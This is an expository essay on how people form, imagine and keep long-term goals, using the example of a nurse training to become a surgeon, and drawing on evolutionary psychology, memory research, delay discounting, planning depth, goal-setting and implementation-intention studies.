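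| Functional | Mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs | A mechanism receives information about an unpaid benefit and signals a violation |
| Implementational | Physical parts and events | Certain brain cells fire |

In their view, Fodor wrote at the intentional level, while evolutionary psychologists write at the functional level. Fodor's modules are the parts of the mind that a central "you" cannot reach or control, so a mind made only of them would have nobody in charge. At the functional level, there is no "you" in addition to the mechanisms, and they consider it "boringly axiomatic" that the mind consists of evolved mechanisms, their by-products and random noise. They recommend that researchers drop the word "module" and state which level they are writing at.

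Egeland replied that many people on both sides use "module" to mean a mechanism that handles a narrow range of subjects. Whether all mental mechanisms are narrow is an empirical question. Unlike Hamilton's rule, the claim that they are cannot be derived from the mathematics of natural selection. Egeland accused Pietraszewski and Wertz of defending modules as a truism while also making the much stronger claim that general-purpose mechanisms are inadequate.

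Egeland is right that a real disagreement remains, but the distinction between levels helps clarify the word "executor". A functional description of a student who wants to become a surgeon would list mechanisms that store information, compare options and direct attention, none of which would itself want to be a surgeon. Her plan would still be real, just as ice cream still has a taste when we describe its molecules.

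### Conscious planning as a route to fitness

If people can reason about almost anything, they might use this ability to work out what would raise their fitness. Richard Alexander proposed that consciousness allows people to build scenarios, and Paul Turke argued that this keeps modern behavior close to what would maximize inclusive fitness. For example, a herder deciding whether to move to a city can picture the wages, the rent and the school, and estimate how many children he could raise there. Humans did not evolve to live in that city, but a good enough forecast could make up for this.

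Tooby and Cosmides answered that planning is itself an adaptation, which depends on ancestral cues to set goals and to judge whether a plan is on course. A woman making a bow, for example, has to know when the wood is dry enough, long before the bow brings in any meat. She also has to judge whether each step is worth the effort. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that feelings help by attaching a value to each kind of act. Borrowing materials from a friend may help her make a bow today and build a shelter next month, so it needs a value of its own.

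Emotions also help select a planner's goals. An insult may make a man want to injure the person responsible, and he can plan his revenge carefully. The evolutionary function of his anger may be to deter future insults, but he need not think about deterrence.

On this account, better planning can lower fitness. People plan thefts to pay for opiates, and an addict who plans better gets more opiates but does not have more children. Tooby and Cosmides mention that poor people in India sometimes sold their blood to buy movie tickets. They conclude that if people maximize anything, it is "ancestral-environment fitness-cue[s]" rather than fitness itself.

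The fertility evidence counts against Alexander and Turke, since couples in rich countries use their foresight to have fewer children than they could raise. Turke himself suggested an explanation that fits the rival view, that people respond to cues that mattered in ancestral environments. A prosperous woman who lives far from her relatives may feel poorer than a woman with little money and a large family around her, and so have fewer children than she could afford. Tooby and Cosmides found this promising. If it is right, her planning relies on an old cue to security, the number of relatives nearby, even though money now matters more.

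Alexander and Turke could still be right about particular decisions, such as where to farm, because the results people want from them often go with having more surviving children. Reasoning can also correct for a misleading cue once someone has a motive to do so. A person with diabetes can learn that a sweet drink is dangerous and pour it away, even though it tastes as good as ever. Tooby and Cosmides would say this person is acting on another evolved motive, such as fear of illness.

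### Old cues and the proof of a theorem

Mathematics is a hard test of the claim that ancestral cues specify people's goals. Andrew Wiles read about Fermat's Last Theorem as a boy of ten and later spent about seven years trying to prove it, mostly in secret. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy

*xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. No forager ever had more children because this is true.

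Tooby and Cosmides's claim could mean that people always want the cue itself. In that case a mathematician wants respect, or the pleasure of solving a puzzle, and the theorem is only a way to get it. The claim could also mean that cues help explain how people acquire their goals, even when those goals contain something new. This second reading is easier to defend but predicts much less.

Suppose a mathematician wins a prize for a proof and then finds a mistake that nobody else is likely to notice. If she wants only respect, she already has it and should keep quiet. If she goes back to work, she is applying a standard she learned from mathematics, that every step must follow from what came before. The word "respect" merely labels her behavior if it is stretched to cover every choice she might make, for example by saying that she fears exposure or wants to respect herself.

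A desire for mastery fits her persistence better, because a flawed proof is a failure even if others admire it. It also explains why she prefers hard problems to easy ones, but not why she stays with this theorem when she would have a better chance of proving another that is just as difficult.

A researcher could turn these labels into explanations by predicting how a person with each motive would behave. Suppose a rival publishes a correct proof first. A mathematician who wanted respect for proving the theorem first should lose interest. One who wanted to know why the theorem is true should read the proof eagerly and feel satisfied. One who wanted to master the problem might put the proof aside and keep trying alone.

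The cue account explains a taste for sugar more fully than it explains a mathematician's desire for a proof. Anything that tastes sweet enough can satisfy the taste for sugar, but a proof satisfies a mathematician only if it meets conditions that earlier mathematicians worked out, and she has to learn those conditions before she can want to meet them. An engineer likewise has to learn what counts as a safe bridge. An evolved desire for respect or skill may have drawn both to their work, but a researcher would also need to know what their teachers taught them and which problems their colleagues thought important to explain why they pursue these particular goals.

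## How people imagine the future and plan for it

Before a 35-year-old head nurse gives up her position to train as a surgeon, she has to form some idea of a job she has never done. She may know facts about it, such as what surgeons earn, or she may picture herself operating on a patient.

When the nurse pictures herself operating, she is engaged in episodic future thinking, which means imagining a specific event in one's own future. *Memory, Future Thinking, and the Self* quotes Atance and O'Neill's description of it as the ability to "project the self forward in time to pre-experience an event." Semantic future thinking is factual knowledge about the future and does not require imagining a scene. The nurse can know that surgical training takes ten years without picturing any of it.

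### From memories to a choice

According to *Spontaneous and deliberate future thinking*, a person who deliberately imagines a future event selects people, places and objects from memory, combines them into a new event and then elaborates on it. The nurse might picture herself performing surgery in an operating room she has worked in, while a surgeon she admires watches. She might then add what the patient's family says afterward. Imagining an event this way is harder than recalling a real one, because the details of a real event already belong together.

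The scene then produces a feeling, such as pride or dread. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit describe this feeling as a forecast of how the event itself would feel in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*. A pleasant forecast adds value to the distant option, so the nurse may turn down an extra shift tonight to study for an entrance exam.

Each step can go wrong. If the nurse remembers only the surgeon's successes, the scene she imagines will leave out the complaints and the paperwork. Rösch and colleagues also note that people tend to overestimate how much and how long a reward will please them. A vivid scene can therefore make a distant goal seem better than it will be.

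### Remembering and imagining

Patients with amnesia gave the first evidence that imagining the future depends on memory. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes K.C., who became profoundly amnesic after brain damage and also seemed unable to imagine his own future. When someone asked another patient, H.M., what he would do the next day, he replied, "whatever is beneficial." K.C.'s brain damage was too widespread to show which part of the brain is needed to imagine the future.

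Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested patients with damage mainly in the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that people need to form new memories of events. They compared five amnesic men with ten people with healthy hippocampi, according to Scientific American's *Amnesiacs Not Only Forget the Past, They Cannot Imagine the Future*. In one task, participants imagined lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay and described what they saw. *From memory to prospection* reports that the patients' scenes lacked spatial coherence. Some patients could imagine only the sky, while the comparison group described detailed scenes.

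Brain imaging of healthy people also links remembering the past to imagining the future. Donna Rose Addis, Daniel Schacter and a colleague asked people in a scanner to think of a past or future event and then elaborate on it. *Shaping the Space* explains that both kinds of event engaged several of the same regions more than a control task did, including the left hippocampus. *Memories of the Future* describes a later experiment in which participants imagined scenarios that combined people, places and objects from their own memories. The hippocampus was more active while they constructed scenarios they later remembered than ones they later forgot. Some of its activity may therefore come from storing the imagined scene rather than building it.

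Schacter and Addis explained the overlap with the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. On this view, as *Time in mind* puts it, the main function of memory for events is to supply details that people can recombine, not to keep an exact record. This would also explain why people misremember, since a system that easily takes events apart may reassemble them incorrectly. Hassabis and his colleague Eleanor Maguire proposed instead that remembering and imagining both depend on the ability to construct a coherent scene. The beach task fits their account well, because the patients had trouble arranging a scene in space even when it was not part of any plan for the future.

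Later cases complicated both accounts. Patient P01 had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and was severely amnesic, but could imagine new scenes normally. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, asked whether P01 was a fluke and found a second such patient, Jon, whose amnesia dated from early in life. In both men, the remaining hippocampal tissue still became active during brain scans, so it may have been enough for imagining. Reports conflict about HC, another patient whose amnesia began early. *From memory to prospection* cites a study in which HC could not generate past or future events, while *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports the opposite. Jon and HC also had their whole childhoods to learn other ways of imagining. The hippocampus normally contributes to imagining the future, but some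 people with very poor memories of their own past can evidently still imagine it.

### Valuing the future without picturing it

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula for the present value *V* of a reward *A* after a delay *D* is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where a higher *k* means a less patient person. Suppose a man finds $80 now and $100 in 30 days equally attractive. His *k* is then about 0.0083 per day. If the formula holds for longer delays, $100 in a year is worth about $25 to him now, and $100 in ten years about $3.

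Amnesic patients often have trouble imagining the future vividly, but in the usual tests they don't discount delayed rewards very steeply. This suggests that people can care about the future without imagining it vividly. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) gave seven amnesic patients and 16 other people hypothetical choices between some money now and $100 after a delay of one day to ten years. The patients' pattern of choices was normal.

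The same people also made choices with real delays. They could look at a photograph immediately with black lines covering part of it, or wait up to 25 seconds to see all of it. This time the patients chose differently, continuing to wait even as the delays got longer, so their problem was a weaker response to delay rather than impatience. Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer hypothetical questions about money from general knowledge, but in the photograph task they have to combine the delays and rewards they have just experienced and recall them for the next choice. With seven patients, the experiment could detect only large differences.

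Damage elsewhere in the brain does make people shortsighted. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* notes that discounting is particularly steep in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people assign value to options. Comparing the two groups of patients suggests that caring about a delayed reward depends more on the ability to value it than on the ability to picture it.

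Amnesic patients can also reason about events that did not happen. *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) found that they did about as well as other people at working out how a complex episode could have gone differently, for example by changing the order of events.

People can therefore make some choices about the future without imagining it vividly. A woman can pay into a pension because she knows she will need an income at 70, even if she never pictures herself at that age. But a sum of money is easy to value because it is already a number. The nurse has no such number for life as a surgeon, so imagining it may be her best way to judge whether she would like it.

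### Imagining events before choosing

Many experiments have tested whether imagining the future makes healthy people more patient. Typically, some participants imagine a specific future event, such as a vacation in six months, while others do a different task. Everyone then chooses between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

Rösch and colleagues combined 174 results from 48 articles on how imagining the future affects choices about money or health. On average, imagining the future shifted choices toward the later reward by 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the middle of the group that imagined the future would be more patient than about 67 percent of the comparison group. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* found a similar average of 0.52 across 47 studies.

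These averages may be somewhat too high, because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. When Rösch and colleagues added estimates of the missing results, the average effect fell to 0.30. The unpublished studies they found had an average effect of 0.31, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The size of the effect depended on what people imagined and who they were.

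| Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Positive events | 0.52 |
| Neutral events | 0.18 |
| Negative events | −0.18 |
| Events directly related to the later reward | 0.71 |
| Events not directly related to it | 0.39 |
| People prone to impulsive choices, such as smokers | 0.60 |
| Other people | 0.37 |

Few studies used negative events, and their result was also indistinguishable from zero. The better-established difference between positive and neutral events supports the idea that imagined scenes affect choices partly through the feelings they produce.

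In the few studies that compared the two, imagining a specific future event increased patience more than thinking about the future in general terms, with an advantage of 0.55. Factual thoughts about the future therefore do not explain the whole effect. Remembering a past event is less reliable. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found in *A fragile effect* that it increased patience only under some conditions and by some measures.

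Participants might choose the later reward because they guess that the researchers want them to. If so, the effect should be larger where the purpose of the study is easier to guess. Rösch and colleagues found no such pattern, and the effect was largest (0.53) in the studies whose purpose was hardest to guess. A direct replication also found the basic result.

Studies disagree on whether amnesic patients benefit from cues to imagine a future event. Rösch and colleagues cite studies in which the cues did not make these patients more willing to wait. In another analysis, most patients did respond to the cues, even though they could not imagine future scenes in detail. If that result holds, part of the effect may come from simply thinking about a personal event in the future.

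Outside the laboratory, the evidence is promising but covers short periods. Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder*, randomly assigned 64 adults who wanted to drink less to practice imagining future events or to do a comparison exercise. Daily practice over about five weeks reduced drinks per day only in the group that imagined the future. *It will be worth it, in the end* describes a study in which imagining the future led people to eat fewer calories in a food court. A medical career requires similar choices for years, and imagining a pleasant future may not help with all of them. Rösch and colleagues mention research in which merely fantasizing about success made people less likely to work for it.

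### How often people think ahead

People think about the future much more often than about the past, but rarely about the distant future. Researchers texted 492 adults in the Chicago area at random times over three days and asked about their most recent thought. About 30 percent of thoughts concerned the future, alone or together with the present or past, and 9 percent concerned the past. *Prospective memories in the wild* reports similar figures, 32 and 6 percent, from another group. In that group, thoughts about the future came to mind spontaneously about as often as deliberately.

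In the Chicago study, 74 percent of the thoughts about the future involved planning. *On the Nature of Everyday Prospection*, a review of research on everyday thoughts, also supports the view that planning is the most common form of imagining the future. Much of this planning is probably simple, since participants could count a reminder to buy milk as a plan. About half of the future thoughts concerned later the same day. Only 14 percent concerned events more than a year away, and 6 percent concerned events more than ten years away. Together, these long-range thoughts made up at most about 6 percent of all thoughts.

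That 6 percent could still matter a great deal. *Conversational Time Travel* cites a diary study in which people noticed about 59 thoughts about the future on a typical day, or one every 16 minutes over 16 waking hours. If a fifth of these looked more than a year ahead, a person would have about 12 such thoughts a day. The nurse needs only a few of them to decide on a medical career, and most of her other plans can then be about nearer tasks, such as this week's chemistry assignment.

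### How far people look ahead

People can look only a limited way ahead because the number of possible plans soon becomes too large to check. Board games let researchers estimate how far. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), people played a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 36-square board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

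Van Opheusden and colleagues built a computer model of how people choose moves in a board game. It estimates how good each possible position is, explores the most promising continuations further and drops the poor ones. It also overlooks some features of the board, as people do. They fitted the model to each player and tested it on moves they had not used for fitting. It predicted 41 percent of these exactly, and helped predict how long players took and where they looked.

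The model matched people's choices best when it looked four to six moves ahead, of which two or three were the player's own. Only the first few moves formed a concrete plan, and the later ones were looser. The estimate also depends on the model, and it fell when van Opheusden and colleagues assumed that players stop thinking once more thought is unlikely to change their choice.

Over five sessions of practice, people's planning depth increased by only about a quarter of a move per session. They also overlooked less, which contributed slightly more to their improvement than deeper planning did. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people may look ahead even less in games they have never played.

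*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In its puzzle, players collect gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some versions require a plan for only the next gem, and others require a plan for up to eight. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* examines the idea that people cope with their limited capacity by deciding when it is worth thinking longer. Even eight steps are far fewer than the days in a medical education.

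### Dividing a ten-year plan

Suppose the nurse tried to plan ten years by comparing every possible sequence of daily actions. If she had just two options each day, such as studying or taking an extra shift, there would be

2³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁹⁹

possible plans. A computer that had checked a trillion plans a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰ of them by now.

She can instead divide the ten years into stages, each with a subgoal, such as getting into medical school. She then works out the details only for the stage she is in. The table is based on her still having two options at every step.

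| What she plans | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, in two-year stages | 5 | 32 |
| The current stage, in half-years | 4 | 16 |
| The current half-year, in months | 6 | 64 |
| The current month, in weeks | 4 | 16 |
| The current week, in days | 7 | 128 |
| Total | | 256 |

She has to compare at most 256 sequences to decide what to do today. If she made a new plan for each stage, half-year, month and week when it began, she would compare about 70,000 sequences over the ten years, or about 19 a day. She does not have to look more than seven steps ahead in any row.

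*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* provides some evidence that people plan in levels, based on where they looked on a map before they set off through it. The nurse also doesn't have to invent her subgoals, because medical schools publish their entry requirements and thousands of earlier students have shown that the stages lead to the job.

Dividing the problem into stages works well only if a good choice in one stage does not depend much on the details of another. If the nurse also wants a child, the best time may depend on her savings, her age and the hours she will work at each stage of her training. Choosing what looks best for each stage separately may leave her no good time to have one. She can reduce this risk by occasionally reviewing the full ten years.

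### Why one future attracts someone

Imagination and subgoals explain how a job ten years away can affect what the nurse does tonight, but not why she wants that job. Another nurse might picture the same operating room just as clearly, feel only dread and stay in her current job. The first nurse may have a stronger desire for respect or mastery, or the two may have learned to admire different things. Even if the capacity to plan is an adaptation, as Tooby and Cosmides argue, it can serve either nurse's aims.

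Memory may still influence which futures people consider. The nurse has watched surgeons for years and can easily imagine being one, but she may never have met a bridge engineer. She might have enjoyed engineering just as much if she had known enough about it to imagine doing it. And however attractive her future in surgery looks tonight, she has to commit to it to keep studying when the feeling fades.

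## How people adopt long-term goals and keep to them

A head nurse could spend years picturing herself as a surgeon without applying to medical school. To become one, she has to decide to do it and start working out how. Prestwich et al. (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, describe an intention as the end of deliberation. A person who has formed one has also set a standard to meet and feels some commitment to it.

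### What changes when someone decides

In the best-known theory of such decisions, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans and distinguished them from desires. The nurse can want both to be a surgeon and to live on an island with no medical school, but she can't sensibly intend both because she can't carry out both plans.

Once a head nurse has decided to become a surgeon, she treats the question as settled and does not weigh surgery against nursing again every morning. Other people can rely on her decision too, so her hospital can start looking for a new head nurse. Her plan also gives her new problems to solve, such as how to get into medical school. If she knows she has to apply but never thinks about how, something has gone wrong with her reasoning, even if she wants to be a surgeon as much as ever. She can also ignore many options because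 they conflict with her plan. If a friend offers her a half share in a café, she can turn it down without working out how much she would enjoy it.

Plans usually begin incomplete. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains Bratman's view that people must fill in the details when the time comes, keep their plans consistent with each other and with their beliefs, and have a special reason before giving one up. This way of planning suits someone who can look only a few steps ahead.

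A person still has to know when to reconsider a goal. The nurse should think again about a career in surgery if she develops a tremor in her hands, but probably not because a colleague makes a discouraging remark. People who reconsider at every setback will rarely finish anything that takes ten years, but a person who never reconsiders may keep training for a job they can no longer do.

One objection to the theory is that deciding to do something foolish does not make it sensible. A man who decides to drive home drunk has no good reason to look for his car keys. Bratman's requirements allow for this, because the man can also make his plans coherent by dropping the intention to drive. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum objects more fundamentally that future-directed intentions play no role in the theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns taking the means to one's ends. He thinks earlier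 philosophers were misled by too narrow an idea of action. If becoming a surgeon counts as one long action, the nurse is already doing it when she studies chemistry, just as a builder laying bricks is already building a house. On this view, she needs no separate rules for intentions. Bratman and Tenenbaum disagree about what makes her conduct rational, but both can accept that she is pursuing an end ten years away.

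Psychologists similarly distinguish choosing a goal from pursuing it. *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020) applies this distinction to behavior change. According to the model, people who are still choosing tend to weigh the arguments for and against a goal fairly evenly. After choosing, they think mostly about when and how to act, and become more optimistic about their chances. That optimism may help the nurse keep going, but may also lead her to overlook signs that she is failing.

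### Specific and difficult goals

According to Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory, people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with an easy one or an instruction to do their best. A person who only means to do their best can count almost any result as a success. A specific, difficult goal directs people's attention to what matters for reaching it and leads them to work harder, keep at it longer and look for better methods. The theory applies only when people have the necessary ability, are committed to the goal and get feedback on their progress.

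Latham and Baldes (1975), in *The Practical Significance of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting*, tested goal setting at six logging operations in Oklahoma. Crews loaded logs onto 36 trucks, which were weighed at the mill. The trucks had been carrying only about 60 percent of the legal weight limit, and the company set a goal of 94 percent. Loads rose to about 80 percent in the first month, fell to about 70 percent in the second, and then rose above 90 percent and stayed there. A crew that raises its loads from 60 to 90 percent can move the same timber in a third fewer trips.

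The mill's scale gave the drivers feedback on every trip. They were already able to load more wood, so the goal seems to have changed what they tried to do. But the study compared the same crews before and after, without a separate comparison group, and the drivers also began competing with one another, which may account for some of the improvement.

Many later experiments compared people given specific, difficult goals with people told to do their best. In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), Locke and Latham reported that the first group performed better, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations in pooled estimates. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with such a goal would do better than 66 to 79 percent of the people told to do their best.

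People can perform better with a harder goal even though they are less likely to reach it. Suppose a student aims for a grade of 75 and gets 76. If she had aimed for 90, she would have missed her goal but got 82. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe research in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones and performed better as a result. Counting how often people reach their goals can therefore understate how much the goals affect them.

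### From tasks to life goals

A career takes decades and gives much less regular feedback than a task that takes hours, such as loading a truck. Some researchers have tried to make up for this by having students write about the lives they want and break those ambitions into specific goals.

The first results came from Morisano, Hirsh and colleagues (2010), who recruited 85 students at McGill University in Montreal who had low grades and felt they were struggling. They randomly assigned 45 of them to spend about two hours writing about their futures, choosing seven or eight goals and planning how to overcome obstacles. These students' average grade rose from 2.25 to 2.91 on a scale where 4 is the usual maximum, an increase of about 0.7 standard deviations. The other 40 students' grades barely changed, and eight of them dropped below a full course load. None of the students who set goals did.

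With groups this small, chance alone could easily move the difference by 0.4 standard deviations. *Goal Setting, Academic Reminders, and College Success* (Dobronyi, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2019) reports a much larger experiment with about 1,400 students at a University of Toronto campus. The experiment used materials from Jordan Peterson, a psychologist who had worked on the McGill study. Some students did a similar exercise, which took most of them one and a half to three hours. Others did a shorter version along with material on the value of effort. Half of the students in both groups could also receive reminders, some of which mentioned their own goals. The comparison group took a personality test.

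Dobronyi and colleagues found no effect over the next two years on grades, credits or whether students stayed enrolled. They could have detected an average improvement of 0.07 standard deviations, a tenth of the effect at McGill. Of their 306 estimates for particular kinds of students, 8 were statistically significant, compared with about 15 expected by chance, and 5 of those 8 were negative.

Differences between the two groups of students may explain some of the contrast. The McGill students had volunteered because they were struggling, while the Toronto students took part for course credit and were mostly in their first year. But if the exercise raised struggling students' grades by 0.7 standard deviations and did nothing for anyone else, the effect would have shown up in the larger Toronto experiment unless struggling students made up less than about a tenth of the sample. About three-quarters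 of students at the Toronto campus had grades below the McGill study's cutoff. Students with low grades do not necessarily feel that they are struggling, but it is more likely that the McGill study overestimated the effect than that the Toronto sample included so few students the exercise could help.

More modest goals have worked better with students. Clark, Gill and colleagues, in *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, report two experiments with almost 4,000 students. In one, students who set goals for how many online practice exams they would complete did more of them and performed better in the course. In the other, students set goals for their performance in the course, which had only small effects. Students have more direct control over whether they take a practice exam than over their grade. The results fit goal-setting theory, since the practice goals specified an action and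 students got quick feedback on it.

The Toronto experiment tested whether two hours of writing about goals adds anything to the goals people already have, and apparently it adds very little. None of this shows that life goals are ineffective. Students in the comparison group surely had ambitions too, and about half already expected to go on to another degree.

### The gap between intentions and actions

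People who intend to do something are more likely to do it, but many do not. In 422 studies that measured intentions first and behavior later, the average correlation between the two was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in behavior. Most of the mismatch comes from people who intend to act and fail to, rather than from people who act without intending to.

People's intentions correlate with their later behavior partly because both reflect what they were already doing. Someone who runs every week will probably intend to run next week, and may go even without thinking about it. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behavior across 465 studies. In the 239 studies that took past behavior into account, the correlation was 0.22.

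Experiments can test whether intentions cause behavior. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. Intentions evidently affect what people do, though the methods used to strengthen them, such as giving people information or practice, may also have influenced behavior in other ways.

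People fail to act on their intentions for some ordinary reasons, such as forgetting. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 percent of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24 percent forgot when they had to divide their attention. People also put off unpleasant tasks, give in to temptation and avoid checking their progress. Few people track what they eat, for example, perhaps because they would rather not know.

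People are most likely to act on intentions that stay the same over time. Intentions based on a person's own feelings and beliefs, or on a sense of moral obligation, tend to be more stable than those that come from social pressure. In a study cited by Conner and Norman, intentions to eat healthily still predicted changes in people's diets six years later, with a correlation of 0.29. A person who intends to eat healthily may eat better for years as a result, even if they break their diet every few weeks.

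### If–then plans

The nurse may sincerely intend to study and still spend most evenings watching television. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) distinguish a goal intention, which states only the result a person wants, from an implementation intention, which also states when, where and how to act, usually as an if–then plan. For example, the nurse could decide, "If I have finished dinner, then I will open my chemistry book." She has made the decision in advance, so she only has to notice that dinner is over.

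*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests of such plans. The plans helped more when people stated them in an if–then form, rehearsed them and were strongly motivated to reach the goal. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The figures for the 642 tests come from The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, and those for children come from *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a 2026 meta-analysis.

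| Evidence | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 94 tests, combined in 2006 | 0.65 |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 |
| The same tests, behavior only | 0.27 |
| The same tests, all outcomes, after a strict correction for bias | 0.15 |
| Children | 0.31 |
| Children, without small studies that had unusually large effects | 0.18 |

Estimates of how much if-then plans help have fallen as the evidence has grown. They remain above zero, but the effect can be small in practical terms. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, combined 12 comparisons covering 2,399 adults and found that people with such plans reported eating about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day. All of the studies relied on what people said they had eaten.

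Official records provide firmer evidence for actions that people need to take only once. In an English study of 114 women, some wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Of these, 92 percent attended, compared with 69 percent of the others. The women were already highly motivated. In a study of more than 287,000 registered Democrats before a 2008 primary election, turnout was 43.8 percent among those assigned to get a call asking about their voting plans and 42.9 percent among those who got no call. That is about one extra voter for every 110 people assigned to get a call, although many of them never answered the phone.

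An if–then plan helps with one particular moment, and a medical education contains thousands of such moments. The nurse could make new plans as her circumstances change, but no experiment has followed anyone doing this for ten years. The longest study in Melum and Martiny-Huenger's analysis lasted 24 months.

### How long life goals last

Researchers have also followed people's broad goals for decades without trying to change them. Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004), in *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, asked students six times over four years how important various life goals were to them. Students who valued a goal more than their classmates did at the start usually still did at the end, although the average importance of most goals fell. Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College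 to Midlife*, followed 251 people from about age 18 to 40 and studied goals that included wealth, family, religion, politics and the arts. Differences between people in how much they valued each goal were moderately to highly stable, depending on the goal.

This is good evidence that what people want out of life does not simply change with their circumstances, but weaker evidence that they keep to particular projects. A woman who cares about helping others at both 18 and 40 may have given up medicine for teaching in between. Her answers would look stable even though she had abandoned the plan she made at 18.

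Graduation rates give a rough idea of how often people complete a plan that takes several years. Dobronyi and colleagues cite figures that 75 percent of students in Ontario complete a degree within six years, compared with 56 percent in the United States. A large minority do not finish in that time, even with deadlines, regular grades and teachers to help them. Some students run out of money or find work they prefer, so dropping out does not always show a lack of commitment.

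Giving up can also be the right thing to do. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003), people who found it easy to let go of goals they could not reach and take up new ones reported greater well-being. Letting go may have made them feel better, but people who already feel well may also find it easier to let go. *Developmental Regulation Before and After a Developmental Deadline* (Heckhausen, Wrosch and Fleeson, 2001) examined a goal with a natural deadline, having a child. Childless women nearing the end of their fertile years tended to concentrate on that goal, while women past that age tended to turn to others. Among the older women, those who had not let go of the goal were worse off psychologically.

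Someone who pursues a goal while it is possible and drops it when it becomes impossible is planning well. To distinguish this from drifting, a researcher would need to know what the person learned before giving up. A nurse who leaves medical school after failing the same exam three times has what Bratman would consider a reason to reconsider her plan. If she leaves because she has been spending her evenings watching a television series, she has drifted away from the plan without reconsidering it.

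### Identity

By the time the nurse qualifies as a surgeon, she may no longer need to remind herself of her goal. When the hospital calls at three in the morning, she goes in because that is what surgeons do, without weighing her sleep against the patient's life. The political scientist James March described this way of deciding in *A Primer on Decision Making* (1994). A person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation, rather than weighing consequences.

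An identity can settle many choices that a person could not have listed in a plan made at 35. Someone who sees herself as a surgeon has reason to avoid drinking the night before an operation, to read about new techniques and to admit a mistake to a patient. In Bratman's terms, her identity works like a very general plan that rules out some options and leaves the details for later. Colleagues and patients reinforce it by expecting her to behave like a surgeon. She also has debts, a license and a contract, so her long career doesn't reflect inner commitment alone.

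Sheeran and Webb cite a study in which people who thought of themselves as exercisers were more likely to carry out their intentions to exercise. Identity may have helped them, but people who exercise regularly also have good reason to call themselves exercisers. Other research suggests that identity can even get in the way. When people intend to do something that serves an identity they want, they become less likely to do it if others notice the intention. If the nurse's friends start calling her "doctor" as soon as she announces her plan, she may already feel so much like one that she studies less.

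### Adopted goals and evolved drives

A surgeon may have chosen her career partly because she wanted respect and enjoys mastering difficult things. Her goal could then be a more specific form of those evolved drives, much as someone who wants "something sweet" decides on a pear. Or it could be independent of them, so that she would keep pursuing it even if it no longer satisfied them.

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that goals can become independent of the motives that first led to them, which he called functional autonomy. A man may go to sea to earn a living and, years later, when he is rich and lives inland, long for the sea itself. His need for money explains how he came to know the sea but not why he still longs for it.

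Lifelong religious celibacy is harder to explain, because a monk or nun who keeps the vow gives up sex and children. One explanation is that celibacy helps relatives reproduce. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studied a Tibetan Buddhist population in western China where parents sometimes sent a son to a monastery. Men with a brother who was a monk had more children, and grandparents with a son who was a monk had more grandchildren.

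Celibacy could still lower the monk's own inclusive fitness. Suppose he gives up two children, and his brothers have three more between them because they don't have to share the family's land and animals with him. By Hamilton's rule, the brothers' extra children are worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to him, which is less than the two he gave up. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they gain one. Micheletti and colleagues' model similarly favored celibacy only if parents made the decision. It may therefore explain why parents send a son away, but not why an adult would choose celibacy against his family's wishes and keep to it for fifty years.

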